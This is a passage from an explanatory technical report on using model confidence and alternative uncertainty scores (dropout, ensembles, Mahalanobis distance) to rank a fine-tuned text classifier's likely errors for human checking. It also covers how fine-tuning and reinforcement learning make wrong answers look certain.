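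Weiss and Tonella also found a flaw in how Feng and colleagues had tested the method. Part of the original evaluation used adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the model fail. Many attacks make the smallest change that alters the predicted class, so the wrong class scores only slightly higher than the correct one. The model's confidence is then low, which makes the error easy to find. On noisier, more realistic distortions of the digit images, the Gini score's APFD was 88%, compared with more than 98% in the original experiments with adversarial examples.

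APFD is almost exactly 1 minus the average position of an error, as a fraction of the list. An APFD of 0.74 for film reviews means that the average error is about 26% of the way down. A perfect list, with every error at the top, would score 1 minus half the error rate, so the maximum is 0.96 when 8% of predictions are wrong. A high APFD doesn't guarantee a high yield in the first few hundred checks, because it depends on the positions of errors throughout the list.

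### Can a more elaborate score find more?

For several years, newer methods did not reliably improve on these simple scores. In 2026, Li and colleagues compared 22 existing methods on images and text. Methods based on the model's probabilities had average ranks from 5.8 to 8.3, where lower is better, while more elaborate methods designed to find errors ranged from 5.8 to 10.7. Some of the elaborate methods came first in a particular setting but did poorly in others.

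Li and colleagues' own method did better than confidence in all 18 of their settings. It compares the model's internal representation of each input with those of training examples from every class. It treats an input as risky if it is close to examples of another class, or far from all examples of the predicted class. For a fine-tuned model that sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, the average error was 9.3% of the way down the list when ranked by confidence and 4.4% when ranked by their method. For news articles the improvement was much smaller, from 14.9% to 13.7%.

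Liu and colleagues instead save copies of the model during training, look for inputs whose probabilities change a lot between copies, and combine this with the final model's margin. On the film reviews, this raised the score over the first 500 checks from 0.50 to 0.70 for the convolutional network and from 0.52 to 0.58 for the transformer. A score of 0.70 is possible with two classes because the older copies add information that the final probabilities lack. The method can't help a company that kept only the final model.

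In *MetaSel*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues (2025) train a separate model to predict a fine-tuned model's errors from its outputs and those of the pretrained model it came from. The idea is that errors are more likely where fine-tuning has changed the model's behaviour. In tests on 68 fine-tuned image classifiers, selecting 1% to 10% of the data, the method found on average 28% to 56% more errors than the methods that most often came second. They did not test it on text, and it takes more work than sorting by a single score.

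These results show that selecting by low confidence misses some errors that another method could find, even with a small budget. It is still a sensible starting point, because a company can use it immediately and then test whether a more complicated score finds enough extra errors to justify the effort.

A count of errors can also exaggerate how much a checker has learned. *DeepGD* (Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2024) points out that many wrong predictions have the same cause, so it groups similar errors and counts the groups. Its method selects inputs that are both uncertain and different from one another. It found up to 4 percentage points more of these groups than the next best method, while random selection did far worse than the others. Variety matters more for understanding why a model fails than for correcting as many labels as possible.

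### Why the yield is not an error rate

The model is wrong on 40% of the 500 messages it is least confident about, but on 8% of all 10,000. Those 500 checks alone can't show the overall error rate, because the other 9,500 messages could not have been selected.

Sampling by risk can avoid this problem, since every prediction has some chance of selection as long as its confidence is below 1. The Hansen-Hurwitz estimator, which Guerriero and colleagues describe, corrects for the unequal chances. If each draw selects prediction i with probability πᵢ, the estimated error rate from n draws is

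(1/n) × Σ zᵢ / (N πᵢ)

where zᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction. An error that the sampling was likely to pick counts for less, and one that it was unlikely to pick counts for more.

In the two-level pool, the risks of all 10,000 messages add up to 800. A message with confidence 0.60 has a selection probability of 0.40/800, so each error found there counts as 0.2. An error found at confidence 0.956 counts as 1.8. On average, half the draws come from each group, and the estimate works out as

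0.5 × 0.40 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.044 × 1.8 = 0.08

which is the true error rate.

This estimate is right on average but can be far off in a single sample. Suppose a wrong prediction has a confidence of 0.9999. Its risk is only 0.0001, so if it is drawn, it counts as 800 errors. In a sample of 500, that would raise the estimated error rate by 160 percentage points. If a model makes many such errors, most samples miss them and underestimate the error rate, while a few greatly overestimate it.

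Finding errors and estimating accuracy therefore work best with different samples. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) introduced DeepEST, which is designed to do both, and warned that tests designed to find failures may not reflect a model's accuracy in use. Asgari and colleagues measured how well DeepEST and other strategies did at each task. This table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated accuracy after 200 checks, with confidence as the score for strategies that use one.

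| Task | Random sampling | DeepEST | RHC sampling | KCenterHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 0.025 | 0.056 | 0.091 | 0.019 |
| Technical debt | 0.034 | 0.082 | 0.117 | 0.028 |
| Vulnerability detection | 0.034 | 0.085 | 0.125 | 0.031 |

RHC sampling found the most errors in clone detection, but its accuracy estimates were typically off by 9 percentage points, even after correction for predictions' unequal chances of being sampled. Random sampling was off by 2.5 points, and KCenterHT by slightly less. KCenterHT divides the predictions into groups with similar risk, samples at random within each group, and weights the results by group size, so confident predictions count in proportion to their number.

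KCenterHT found only 41.7 errors in clone detection, about the same as random sampling. A company that wants to correct as many labels as possible and also know its error rate can use most of its checks on the least confident predictions and the rest on a random audit. The audit can also show how many errors remain.

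## How well confidence ranks the errors of fine-tuned language models

Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and Mahalanobis distance are three general-purpose alternatives to plain confidence. All three require more computation than sorting by the top probability. On language models, dropout and distance rank errors better than plain confidence on some tasks but not others. Ensembles did so on every task in a large 2022 comparison, but they require fine-tuning several models. Even a large improvement in a published score can help a checker find only a few more errors.

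### Dropout, ensembles and distance

Monte Carlo dropout runs the model perhaps 20 times on the same input, each time with a different random set of neurons switched off, and averages the probabilities. Suppose an ordinary run gives "billing" a probability of 0.90 for each of two messages. Four runs with dropout give 0.91, 0.88, 0.90 and 0.91 for the first message, and 0.95, 0.35, 0.90 and 0.80 for the second. The averages are 0.90 and 0.75, so the second message moves up the list for checking. One can also rank messages by how much the probabilities vary between runs.

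A deep ensemble averages the probabilities of several models, each fine-tuned separately for the same task. An ensemble of five models needs about five times as much storage as a single model, and about five times as much compute to train and run.

Mahalanobis distance doesn't use the output probabilities. It takes the vector of numbers h that the model computes for an input just before the final layer, and measures how far h lies from the average vector μ꜀ of the training examples in each class c. The score is the smallest of these distances:

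min over c of (h − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ꜀)

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the training examples spread around their class averages. Dividing by it makes a deviation add less to the score in directions where examples vary a lot. If the directions are uncorrelated, a deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score where the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 where it is 3. The method needs a single run per message and access to the training data.

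### ELECTRA and DeBERTa in 2022

In *Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection*, Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues (2022) compared these scores on two then-modern language models, ELECTRA with 110 million parameters and DeBERTa with 138 million. Three of their four tasks have two classes. The model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing in MRPC, whether a film review is positive in SST-2, and whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA. The fourth, CoNLL-2003, is to tag the words that belong to names of people, organisations and places. They used only a tenth of the training data for SST-2 and CoNLL-2003.

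The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve for ELECTRA, averaged over six training runs with different random seeds. Lower is better. The areas are not scaled to the size of the test set, so they can be compared only within a row.

| Task | Confidence | Dropout | Ensemble | Mahalanobis | Best Mahalanobis variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 22.3 | 14.4 | 13.0 | 13.7 | 12.0 |
| SST-2 | 17.9 | 14.0 | 12.1 | 13.1 | 11.8 |
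| CoLA | 49.5 | 43.0 | 43.7 | 41.7 | 37.8 |
| Name tagging, per word | 6.1 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| Name tagging, per sentence | 18.8 | 15.8 | 13.9 | 17.1 | 16.9 |

Confidence does worst on all three classification tasks. But on word tagging, dropout does as well as confidence, distance does worse, and only the ensemble does clearly better. The results for DeBERTa are similar, except that distance does slightly better than confidence on word tagging, with an area of 4.8 against 5.3.

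The variants in the last column change how the model is trained, so they don't help a company that already has its model. Some limit how far the final layer can stretch distances, and some add terms to the training objective. Plain Mahalanobis distance reduces the MRPC area from 22.3 to 13.7 without changing the training. Much of confidence's weakness on that task depends on the training method. When Vazhentsev and colleagues added a training penalty for wrong predictions with higher confidence than right ones, the area for plain confidence fell to 14.6.

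The 22.3 figure is also unstable. Its standard deviation across the six runs is 8.1, compared with 1.3 for the best distance variant, so the gap could be much smaller or larger with a different seed.

### From areas to errors found

On MRPC, ELECTRA was right 88.4% of the time. Vazhentsev and colleagues simulated a person correcting the least certain predictions and plotted the accuracy of the combined system. Checking the 20% of predictions with the lowest confidence raised accuracy to about 94.7%. This removed about 6.3 of the 11.6 percentage points of error, a recall of 54%. Random checks would find 20% of the errors, so the lift is 2.7. The yield is 6.3/20, or about 32%.

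The same calculation works for the other scores. The paper gives only one starting accuracy, so the recalls below use it for every method, although some methods change how the model is trained and may have a different starting accuracy.

| Score | Accuracy after checking 20% | Recall | Accuracy after checking 40% | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 94.7% | 54% | 96.8% | 72% |
| Best Mahalanobis variant | 95.2% | 59% | 98.5% | 87% |
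| Ensemble | 95.6% | 62% | 98.2% | 84% |
| Dropout, modified training | 96.0% | 66% | not given | not given |

The best distance variant has an area 46% smaller than that of confidence, yet at 20% it finds only 59% of the errors instead of 54%. One reason is that these accuracies are medians over the six runs, while the areas are means, which a single bad run can inflate. Another is that the area gives most weight to errors at the confident end of the list. If an error is in position k of n, counting from the most confident prediction, it raises the risk at every coverage from k/n upwards. With areas computed as a sum over all cutoffs, it adds about

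1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n ≈ ln(n/k)

With 400 predictions, an error in position 4 adds about 4.6, one in position 200 adds 0.7, and one in position 360 adds 0.1. A score that moves a few errors from the top of the list to the middle can therefore reduce the area a lot without changing which 80 predictions a person checks. The distance variant's advantage is larger when a person checks 40% of the predictions, because the checks then reach further up the list.

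The test set has only about 400 pairs of sentences, of which ELECTRA gets about 46 wrong. Checking 80 pairs finds roughly 25 of these errors when the pairs are chosen by confidence and 30 when they are chosen by dropout. A difference of five errors is weak evidence for preferring one score, but it would matter to the company if it held. Among 10,000 messages with the same error rate, 2,000 checks would find about 760 errors using dropout and 630 using confidence.

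Vazhentsev and colleagues also report how often a correct prediction has lower confidence than a wrong one, as a share of all pairs of predictions. If the error rate is r, only r(1 − r) of the pairs contain a correct prediction followed by a wrong one, so

AUROC = 1 − (share of misordered pairs) / (r(1 − r))

For MRPC, the shares are 2.58% for confidence, 1.88% for plain Mahalanobis distance and 1.76% for dropout. With r at 0.116, these correspond to AUROCs of about 0.75, 0.82 and 0.83. Dropout is slightly ahead of plain distance by this measure but slightly behind by area.

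### Models with seven billion parameters

Distance scores did much worse on larger models. In *AdUE*, Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two models of about ELECTRA's size and two with 7 billion parameters. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The five tasks were CoLA, SST-2, SST-5 (film reviews on a five-point scale), newsgroup posts and toxic language. These are the AUROCs for detecting errors, averaged here over the five tasks.

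| Model | Confidence | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | AdUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| RoBERTa | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

On ELECTRA, Mahalanobis distance ranks errors better than confidence does on CoLA and SST-2, as it did in 2022, but by less than 2 points. On LLaMA-2 and Qwen, Mahalanobis distance is only slightly better than chance.

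One possible reason is the size of the internal vectors. Those of LLaMA-2-7B have 4,096 numbers, so the covariance matrix has more than 8 million distinct entries to estimate from CoLA's fewer than 9,000 training examples. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the training data as a whole, recovers part of the lost performance but still ranks errors much worse than confidence does on both large models.

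Zabolotnyi and colleagues' method, AdUE, adjusts the model's confidence by training a copy of its final layer to predict which training examples the model gets wrong. Two penalties keep the new score close to the original confidence and the new weights close to the old ones. The AUROC improves by about one point on average and by 2.2 points at most, and it doesn't change in three of the 20 combinations of model and task.

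Raising the AUROC by one point, from 0.77 to 0.78, would put roughly 9 more errors among the 500 least confident messages, increasing the total from about 177 to about 186. This estimate uses the company's error rate of 8% and assumes that the scores of right and wrong predictions follow two bell curves of equal width. Real confidence scores don't follow bell curves, so the difference is more useful than the totals.

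The AUROC of confidence depends far more on the task than on the model. It ranges from 0.83 to 0.86 across the four models for newsgroup posts, and from 0.60 to 0.61 for SST-5. Increasing model size from 110 million to 7 billion parameters hardly changes it.

### Chat models

A broader study of chat models did find that confidence ranks errors better in more accurate models. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability each model gave to the letter it chose. Their developers had fine-tuned the models for general conversation, not for the test questions. The table shows six of the models.

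| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.08 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69% | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | 0.22 | 0.76 |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 78% | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 0.09 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 0.17 | 0.84 |

Across all 15 models, accuracy correlated with AUROC at 0.81 but hardly at all with calibration error. Most were badly overconfident, giving probabilities above 0.95 to groups of answers that were right only 60% of the time. Falcon 7B had the lowest calibration error but ranked errors the worst. The two Llama models ranked errors about equally well, although the older one's calibration error was more than twice as large.

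Guessing probably explains part of the correlation. A model that knows few of the answers gets many of its correct ones by luck, and its probabilities can't distinguish lucky guesses from unlucky ones. Accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences in AUROC, though. Mixtral and GPT-3.5 Turbo were right about equally often, but their AUROCs differ by 15 points. Plaut and colleagues also found much lower AUROCs on WinoGrande than on the other datasets, even though the models were about as accurate on it.

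The models were then allowed to abstain when their confidence fell below a threshold, which was chosen using only 20 labelled questions. With one point for a right answer and minus two for a wrong one, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2.5 to 27.9 out of 100. GPT-4o's score rose only from 59.9 to 61.4, since it made fewer errors to begin with.

All 15 models date from 2024 or earlier, and Plaut and colleagues could not include reasoning models such as o1 because their interface did not provide probabilities. It is also unclear whether the correlation holds for models fine-tuned for one task. Zabolotnyi and colleagues' results give little sign that it does, at least for size.

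### Why comparisons disagree

Results on image classification seem to contradict the 2022 results on text. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested methods from four research fields on ordinary test images, corrupted images, unfamiliar subtypes of known classes and new classes. None of the published methods beat their softmax baselines across this range. Mahalanobis distance did worse than plain confidence on all six ordinary test sets and was mainly useful for new classes.

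The results conflict partly because the two papers define the baseline differently. Jaeger and colleagues count the top probability averaged over dropout runs as a softmax baseline, while Vazhentsev and colleagues treat it as an alternative to softmax. For the smaller of Jaeger and colleagues' two types of image model, this averaging improved the area on all six ordinary test sets, so both papers' results show that dropout can help. Their results still differ on distance, where Zabolotnyi and colleagues' results for 7-billion-parameter models resemble those for the image classifiers.

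The results also depend on the language task. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) fine-tuned BERT and evaluated it on 17 datasets. No method consistently and considerably beat confidence. Dropout was best on duplicate sentence detection, which was also tested with MRPC. On natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, dropout improved the area by only 0.28 on average. A study that used only MRPC would make dropout look much better than one that used only inference tasks.

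*Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks* (Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2024) found a similar result for natural language inference with a newer version of DeBERTa. The area in excess of a perfect ordering was 31.3 for confidence, 32.3 for dropout and 32.0 for Vazhentsev and colleagues' distance method, with standard deviations above 2.

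Their own score reached 23.8. To compute it, they find the 32 training examples closest to each input and check how near they are and how many have the predicted label. They then multiply all the logits for that input by a number that is lower when the neighbours are distant or mostly have other labels. This works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input, so unlike a single temperature, it can reorder predictions even when there are only two classes. Li and colleagues' method, which also compares inputs with training examples of each class, also beat confidence in all their tests. The labels of similar training examples may therefore be more useful than distance alone.

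#### Different measures, different winners

Which confidence score ranks best can depend on the measure used to evaluate it. In *To Predict or Not to Predict?*, Khallaf and Sharoff (2026) fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT to separate simple sentences from complex ones, and compared confidence scores by nine measures in five languages. They calculated how closely the measures agreed using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. AUROC agreed well with a normalised area under the risk-coverage curve, with τ between 0.57 and 0.80. It agreed much less with the model's performance after setting aside the least confident 5% of predictions, with τ between 0.01 and 0.34.

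For a company that can check only 5% of its messages, the yield at that budget is therefore a better test than AUROC.

The paper's abstract favours dropout, but its results section describes Mahalanobis distance as the most reliable choice overall, so it is hard to name a best method. In its experiments, plain confidence was competitive when the test sentences resembled the training data. Setting aside the 10% of these sentences with the lowest confidence raised the macro F1 score, which averages performance over the two classes, from 0.81 to 0.85 on the rest. On other kinds of text, dropout did better than plain confidence.

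#### Tuning and different sets of errors

Vazhentsev and colleagues tuned some of their methods, including the distance variants, to minimise the area on held-out data, while plain confidence has no settings to tune. Their "best variant" is also the best of several on the test data, which slightly inflates its result. A company would need labelled messages to repeat the tuning and might not get the same gain, though none of this invalidates the comparison.

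Methods are harder to compare when one changes the predictions as well as the score. Each method is then tested on its own set of errors, and a method can raise its AUROC by adding mistakes that are easy to detect. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of ConfidNet, an extra network that learns to estimate the probability of the correct class. On two sets of small photographs, ConfidNet had a higher AUROC than dropout, but dropout made the classifier more accurate and had a lower (better) area under the risk-coverage curve.

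The same caution applies to one of the largest gains on text. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) reports an average AUROC of 0.92 for its own method on six language models, compared with 0.76 for entropy from the models' logits. The methods differ in accuracy, so they don't all rank the same errors. The most accurate of the four baselines had an AUROC of only 0.58.

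#### Rounding

Confidence sometimes ranks errors badly because of rounding. When one logit is far above the others, the top probability is so close to 1 that the computer stores it as exactly 1, and all such predictions are tied. With two classes, this happens once the gap between the logits reaches about 17 in the usual 32-bit format, or about 8 in a common 16-bit format.

For one of Jaeger and colleagues' image models, rounding affected 82% of predictions in 32-bit format. The AUROC was 0.69 with 16 bits, 0.86 with 32 bits and 0.95 with 64 bits.

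These ties are among the most confident predictions, so they don't change which 500 messages a company checks first. But they can make confidence look worse than it is in a comparison, especially by a measure such as the area, which gives most weight to the confident end. Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64 bits before the softmax. Another fix is to sort by the sum of the other classes' probabilities, because floating-point numbers are more precise near 0 than near 1.

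### Trying a second score

Dropout takes much longer to run than confidence. On the MNLI test set, Hashimoto and colleagues needed 8 seconds for plain confidence, 9 for their nearest-neighbour score and 158 for dropout. Khallaf and Sharoff measured 1.6 seconds for confidence, 5.8 for Mahalanobis distance and 21 for dropout on each part of their data. Even a twentyfold increase in computing time may matter little to a company whose staff spend more than eight hours reading 500 messages. An ensemble is a bigger commitment because it requires more fine-tuning.

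The company can find out whether a second score is worth using with fairly little extra reading. Suppose it ranks all 10,000 messages by both confidence and dropout, and the two lists of 500 have 380 messages in common. Both scores find the same errors among those 380, so they can differ only in how many they find among the 120 messages unique to each list. Staff who have already read the confidence list need to read only the 120 messages unique to the dropout list.

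If they find 45 errors in the messages that only dropout flags and 30 in those that only confidence flags, the difference of 15 is about twice its standard deviation of 7. That would be reasonable evidence for switching to dropout on this task, while a difference of five could easily be due to chance.

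## How fine-tuning makes wrong answers look certain

During fine-tuning, a language model can keep growing more confident after it has stopped getting more accurate. It then assigns high probabilities to its wrong answers on new messages as well as its right ones. This can make a confidence threshold nearly useless, even if sorting by confidence still puts many errors near the low end of the list.

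### Why confidence keeps rising

Fine-tuning for classification usually minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for each training example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. The loss is 0.51 when p is 0.60 and 0.01 when p is 0.99. It reaches zero only when p is exactly 1, which no finite logits can produce. So when the model classifies a training example correctly, widening the gap between the correct class's logit and the others still reduces the loss.

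This loss heavily penalizes confident errors, but only those in the training data. A large model can often learn to classify nearly every example in a small training set correctly, which leaves hardly any errors to limit its confidence. On new messages, the wider gaps then appear whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

Suppose a two-class model classifies all training messages and 92% of new messages correctly, with the same gap between the two logits for every message. As the gap grows, the average losses change as follows.

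| Logit gap | Confidence | Loss on training messages | Loss on new messages | Accuracy on new messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.083 | 0.28 | 92% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.34 | 92% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.48 | 92% |

The training loss keeps falling, but the loss on new messages is lowest when confidence equals accuracy and then rises. A company can watch for this by tracking both loss and accuracy on labelled messages held out of training.

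The same thing happens with three classes. The parcel complaint had logits of 3.2, 2.5 and 0.4, which gave the model a confidence of 0.64 in "billing". If further training doubled all three logits, the confidence would rise to 0.80, and if it quadrupled them, to 0.94. If the right label were "delivery", the model would be making the same mistake with much more confidence.

### Training on what the model already knows

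The effect depends partly on what the training examples contain. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, sorted multiple-choice science questions by whether the language model Llama 3 8B could already answer them. They counted a question as known if the model got it right with all ten different prompts, and as unknown if it never got it right, even over repeated samples. They then fine-tuned the model on either known or unknown questions, using the same number in each case.

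In the model trained on known questions, accuracy on the test set levelled off after about 200 training steps, but confidence kept rising. Its average confidence ended above 85% for both right and wrong answers. In the model trained on unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, the AUROC was 0.77 for the first model and 0.85 for the second. The two models were trained separately and make different errors, so these figures don't show that either model's ranking got worse during training.

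This probably happens because training on questions the model already answers correctly can do little for its accuracy and mostly raises its confidence. Many of the company's training messages are probably like this, since a pretrained model can recognise an ordinary complaint about a bill. But leaving them out is not a reliable fix. When Wang and colleagues removed a quarter of the known questions, calibration improved on one dataset and got worse on another.

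### High accuracy can hide overconfidence

The usual measures can miss this problem in an accurate model. Suppose a classifier is right 98% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 1. Its expected calibration error is only 0.02, although all its errors have the highest possible confidence. A less accurate classifier could have a calibration error of 0.04 and still give most of its errors low confidence.

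In *When High Accuracy Hides Poor Calibration*, Fonseca, Prenassi and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in text classification when they compared fine-tuned language models with logistic regression, an older statistical method that tends to produce well-calibrated probabilities. The language models were more accurate but markedly overconfident. On standard measures, they still sometimes looked better calibrated than logistic regression, because their many correct predictions outweighed their overconfidence on the few errors.

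The ordinary Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Fonseca and colleagues propose a Balanced Brier Score, which balances the contributions of right and wrong predictions at each level of confidence. The language models did substantially worse by this measure. But giving errors extra weight can penalise a model whose probabilities are all accurate, since such a model should still be wrong on one in twenty of the predictions it makes at 0.95.

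### Thresholds fail before rankings do

Overconfidence can ruin a threshold without changing the order of the predictions, as in Bernhardt and colleagues' simulation. For example, if further training triples every logit gap in a two-class model, a threshold of 0.80 flags only the messages whose confidence used to be below about 0.61. The ranking gets worse only if wrong answers gain confidence relative to right ones, so that their confidence scores overlap more.

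Xie and colleagues had a chat model, Qwen3-4B, answer trivia questions and look up extra documents whenever its confidence in its answer was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that led to a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because most confidences were close to 0 or 1. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change raised the share from 2% to 84%.

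It is less clear whether fine-tuning also harms the ranking of outputs by confidence. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) measured this ranking before and after fine-tuning for six models, 12 confidence scores and three tasks: translation, answering questions about a passage, and school mathematics. It did not cover classification. The paper calls its measure calibration, but the measure compares the ranking with a perfect one and a random one. The ranking got worse in 112 of the 216 combinations of model, score and task, and better in 104. The paper concludes that one can't predict which way it will change.

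This nearly even split may be an artefact. In all 18 combinations of model and task, the reported changes for average token entropy and average token probability are about the same size but have opposite signs. For one model on the passage questions, they were −0.638 and +0.626. High entropy means low confidence, so we would expect this pattern if the study had ranked outputs by entropy without reversing the order.

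Average token probability is the score most like a classifier's confidence. Its ranking improved in 13 of the 18 combinations, and four of the five declines were on mathematics. The improvements are hard to interpret because some outputs before fine-tuning were not real attempts at the task. The paper gives stronger evidence that the ranking can change quickly. In one case the ranking measure moved by 0.29 between one pass through the training data and the next, so it's worth checking the ranking again after each round of training.

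### Supervised and reinforcement training

Reinforcement learning trains a model to earn a reward, and for classification the reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This gives it a stronger tendency towards certainty than the cross-entropy loss has. Suppose 64% of messages just like the parcel complaint concern billing and 36% concern delivery, and the model answers "billing" with probability q. Its expected reward is

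0.64q + 0.36(1 − q) = 0.36 + 0.28q

which is highest when q is 1. The average cross-entropy loss on the same messages is

−0.64 ln q − 0.36 ln(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is 0.64. With enough varied data, supervised fine-tuning therefore moves the probability towards the true share, while reinforcement learning moves it towards 1.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Its loss depends on how much training has widened the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers, multiplied by a constant, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.05. In the parcel example, the loss is lowest when 0.05 times the widening equals ln(0.64/0.36), or 0.58. The gap therefore has to widen by 11.5, and a model that started undecided would end with a confidence of 0.99999.

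Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same 35,000 examples from seven tasks. Four were classification tasks, such as sorting news articles into four topics. In the other three, the model judged whether its own written answer was correct. For reinforcement learning, they used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which compares several sampled answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely.

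| Training | Mean AUROC, all tasks | Mean AUROC, classification | AUROC, news articles | Mean calibration error, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the chat model | 0.806 | 0.795 | 0.750 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 0.879 | 0.857 | 0.842 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 0.809 | 0.778 | 0.700 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 0.785 | 0.791 | 0.751 | 0.117 |

GRPO and DPO had mixed effects on how reliable the model's confidence was, although the paper's abstract reports that both made it less reliable. GRPO left the mean AUROC almost unchanged but lowered AUROC on news articles by five points. DPO lowered the mean by two points. Calibration error fell with both methods. Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy, since the models' confidence was still nearly 100% for most answers. Supervised fine-tuning clearly did best, but these results come from one small model.

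The news articles show how a confidence threshold can fail while ranking by confidence still works. Xie and colleagues sorted the articles by confidence and divided them into ten equal groups. After GRPO, the least confident group had an average confidence of 0.965, yet 39% of its predictions were wrong. A threshold of 0.90 could have flagged at most 3.5% of all the articles, but checking the least confident tenth would have found 35% of the errors, a lift of 3.5. After supervised fine-tuning, the least confident tenth had an average confidence of 0.65 and contained 43% of the errors.

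After GRPO, confidence predicted errors poorly among the more confident groups. The sixth and seventh groups had error rates of 11% and 13%, higher than the 7 to 8% in the three less confident groups before them.

#### Models that reason before they answer

Many models trained with reinforcement learning write out their reasoning before giving a label. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues argue in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* that the label's probability is then a poor indicator of whether the label is right. They sampled 64 answers per question from three Qwen3 models on common-sense questions and content moderation. In at least 94% of the samples, the label had a probability above 0.99.

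They then replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning it had written for another question, which led to a different label. The model switched to the new label in 92 to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. The label seems to mostly copy the conclusion of the reasoning, so its probability measures how clearly the reasoning points to that label. Any doubt about the answer would have to show up earlier, for example as different conclusions when the model reasons through the same message several times.

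After GRPO, these models were about 3 percentage points more accurate than after supervised fine-tuning, but also much more overconfident. On content moderation, the calibration error of the 8-billion-parameter model was 0.17 at the start, 0.11 after GRPO and 0.04 after supervised fine-tuning. Yaldiz and colleagues don't report AUROC, so it isn't clear how much the ranking differed.

#### Why supervised fine-tuning can help or harm

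Supervised fine-tuning reduced overconfidence in these experiments partly because the starting models were so overconfident. Developers turn a pretrained base model into a chat model by training it to follow instructions, often with reinforcement learning at the end. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and chat versions of six models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Calibration error was higher in the chat versions by 0.16 on average, and for Qwen3-4B it rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

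When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked the models whether a given answer was true, the models were on average 16 percentage points more confident if the answer appeared as their own than if it appeared as the user's. A company that asks a chat model to rate its own labels could therefore try presenting each label as a customer service agent's choice.

The amount of data and the length of training also matter. Xie and colleagues went through their 35,000 examples only about one and a half times. Estienne, Vera and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting Language Models to Produce Good Class Probabilities for Classification Tasks*, trained on between 32 and 2,464 examples until the training loss stopped improving. One of their five datasets, the collection of bank customers' requests called Banking77, is close to the company's task.

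Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B gave very poor probabilities on Banking77. Its cross-entropy was 3.6 times that of a baseline that ignores the message and always predicts the class frequencies. Fine-tuning greatly improved both the predictions and the probabilities, but the fine-tuned models were still overconfident because they had overfitted the small training sets.

So the studies can all be right, because supervised fine-tuning can correct a chat model's overconfidence, and long training on a small set can bring some of it back. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, more of it came back when the model already knew the training examples. A company that trains on a few thousand labelled messages until the loss stops falling is closer to Estienne and colleagues' situation than to Xie and colleagues'.

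### When confidence rounds to exactly 1

Rounding also creates ties among very high confidences, and how soon they appear depends on the number format. With two classes and a logit gap of g, the confidence is about e^(−g) below 1. In the usual 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers just below 1 are 2⁻²⁴ apart, and a value within half that distance of 1 rounds to 1. The confidence therefore rounds to 1 when e^(−g) is less than 2⁻²⁵, which means g is above 25 ln 2, or about 17.3. The same calculation gives much lower limits for the two common 16-bit formats.

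| Format | Spacing just below 1 | Logit gap at which confidence becomes 1 | Confidences stored as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2⁻²⁴ | 17.3 | above 0.99999997 |
| float16 | 2⁻¹¹ | 8.3 | above 0.99976 |
| bfloat16 | 2⁻⁸ | 6.2 | above 0.998 |

If the program also rounds the sum in the softmax formula, ties begin at slightly smaller gaps. Saving confidences to three decimal places also creates ties, since everything above 0.9995 becomes 1.000. That loses more detail than float16 does, but less than bfloat16 does.

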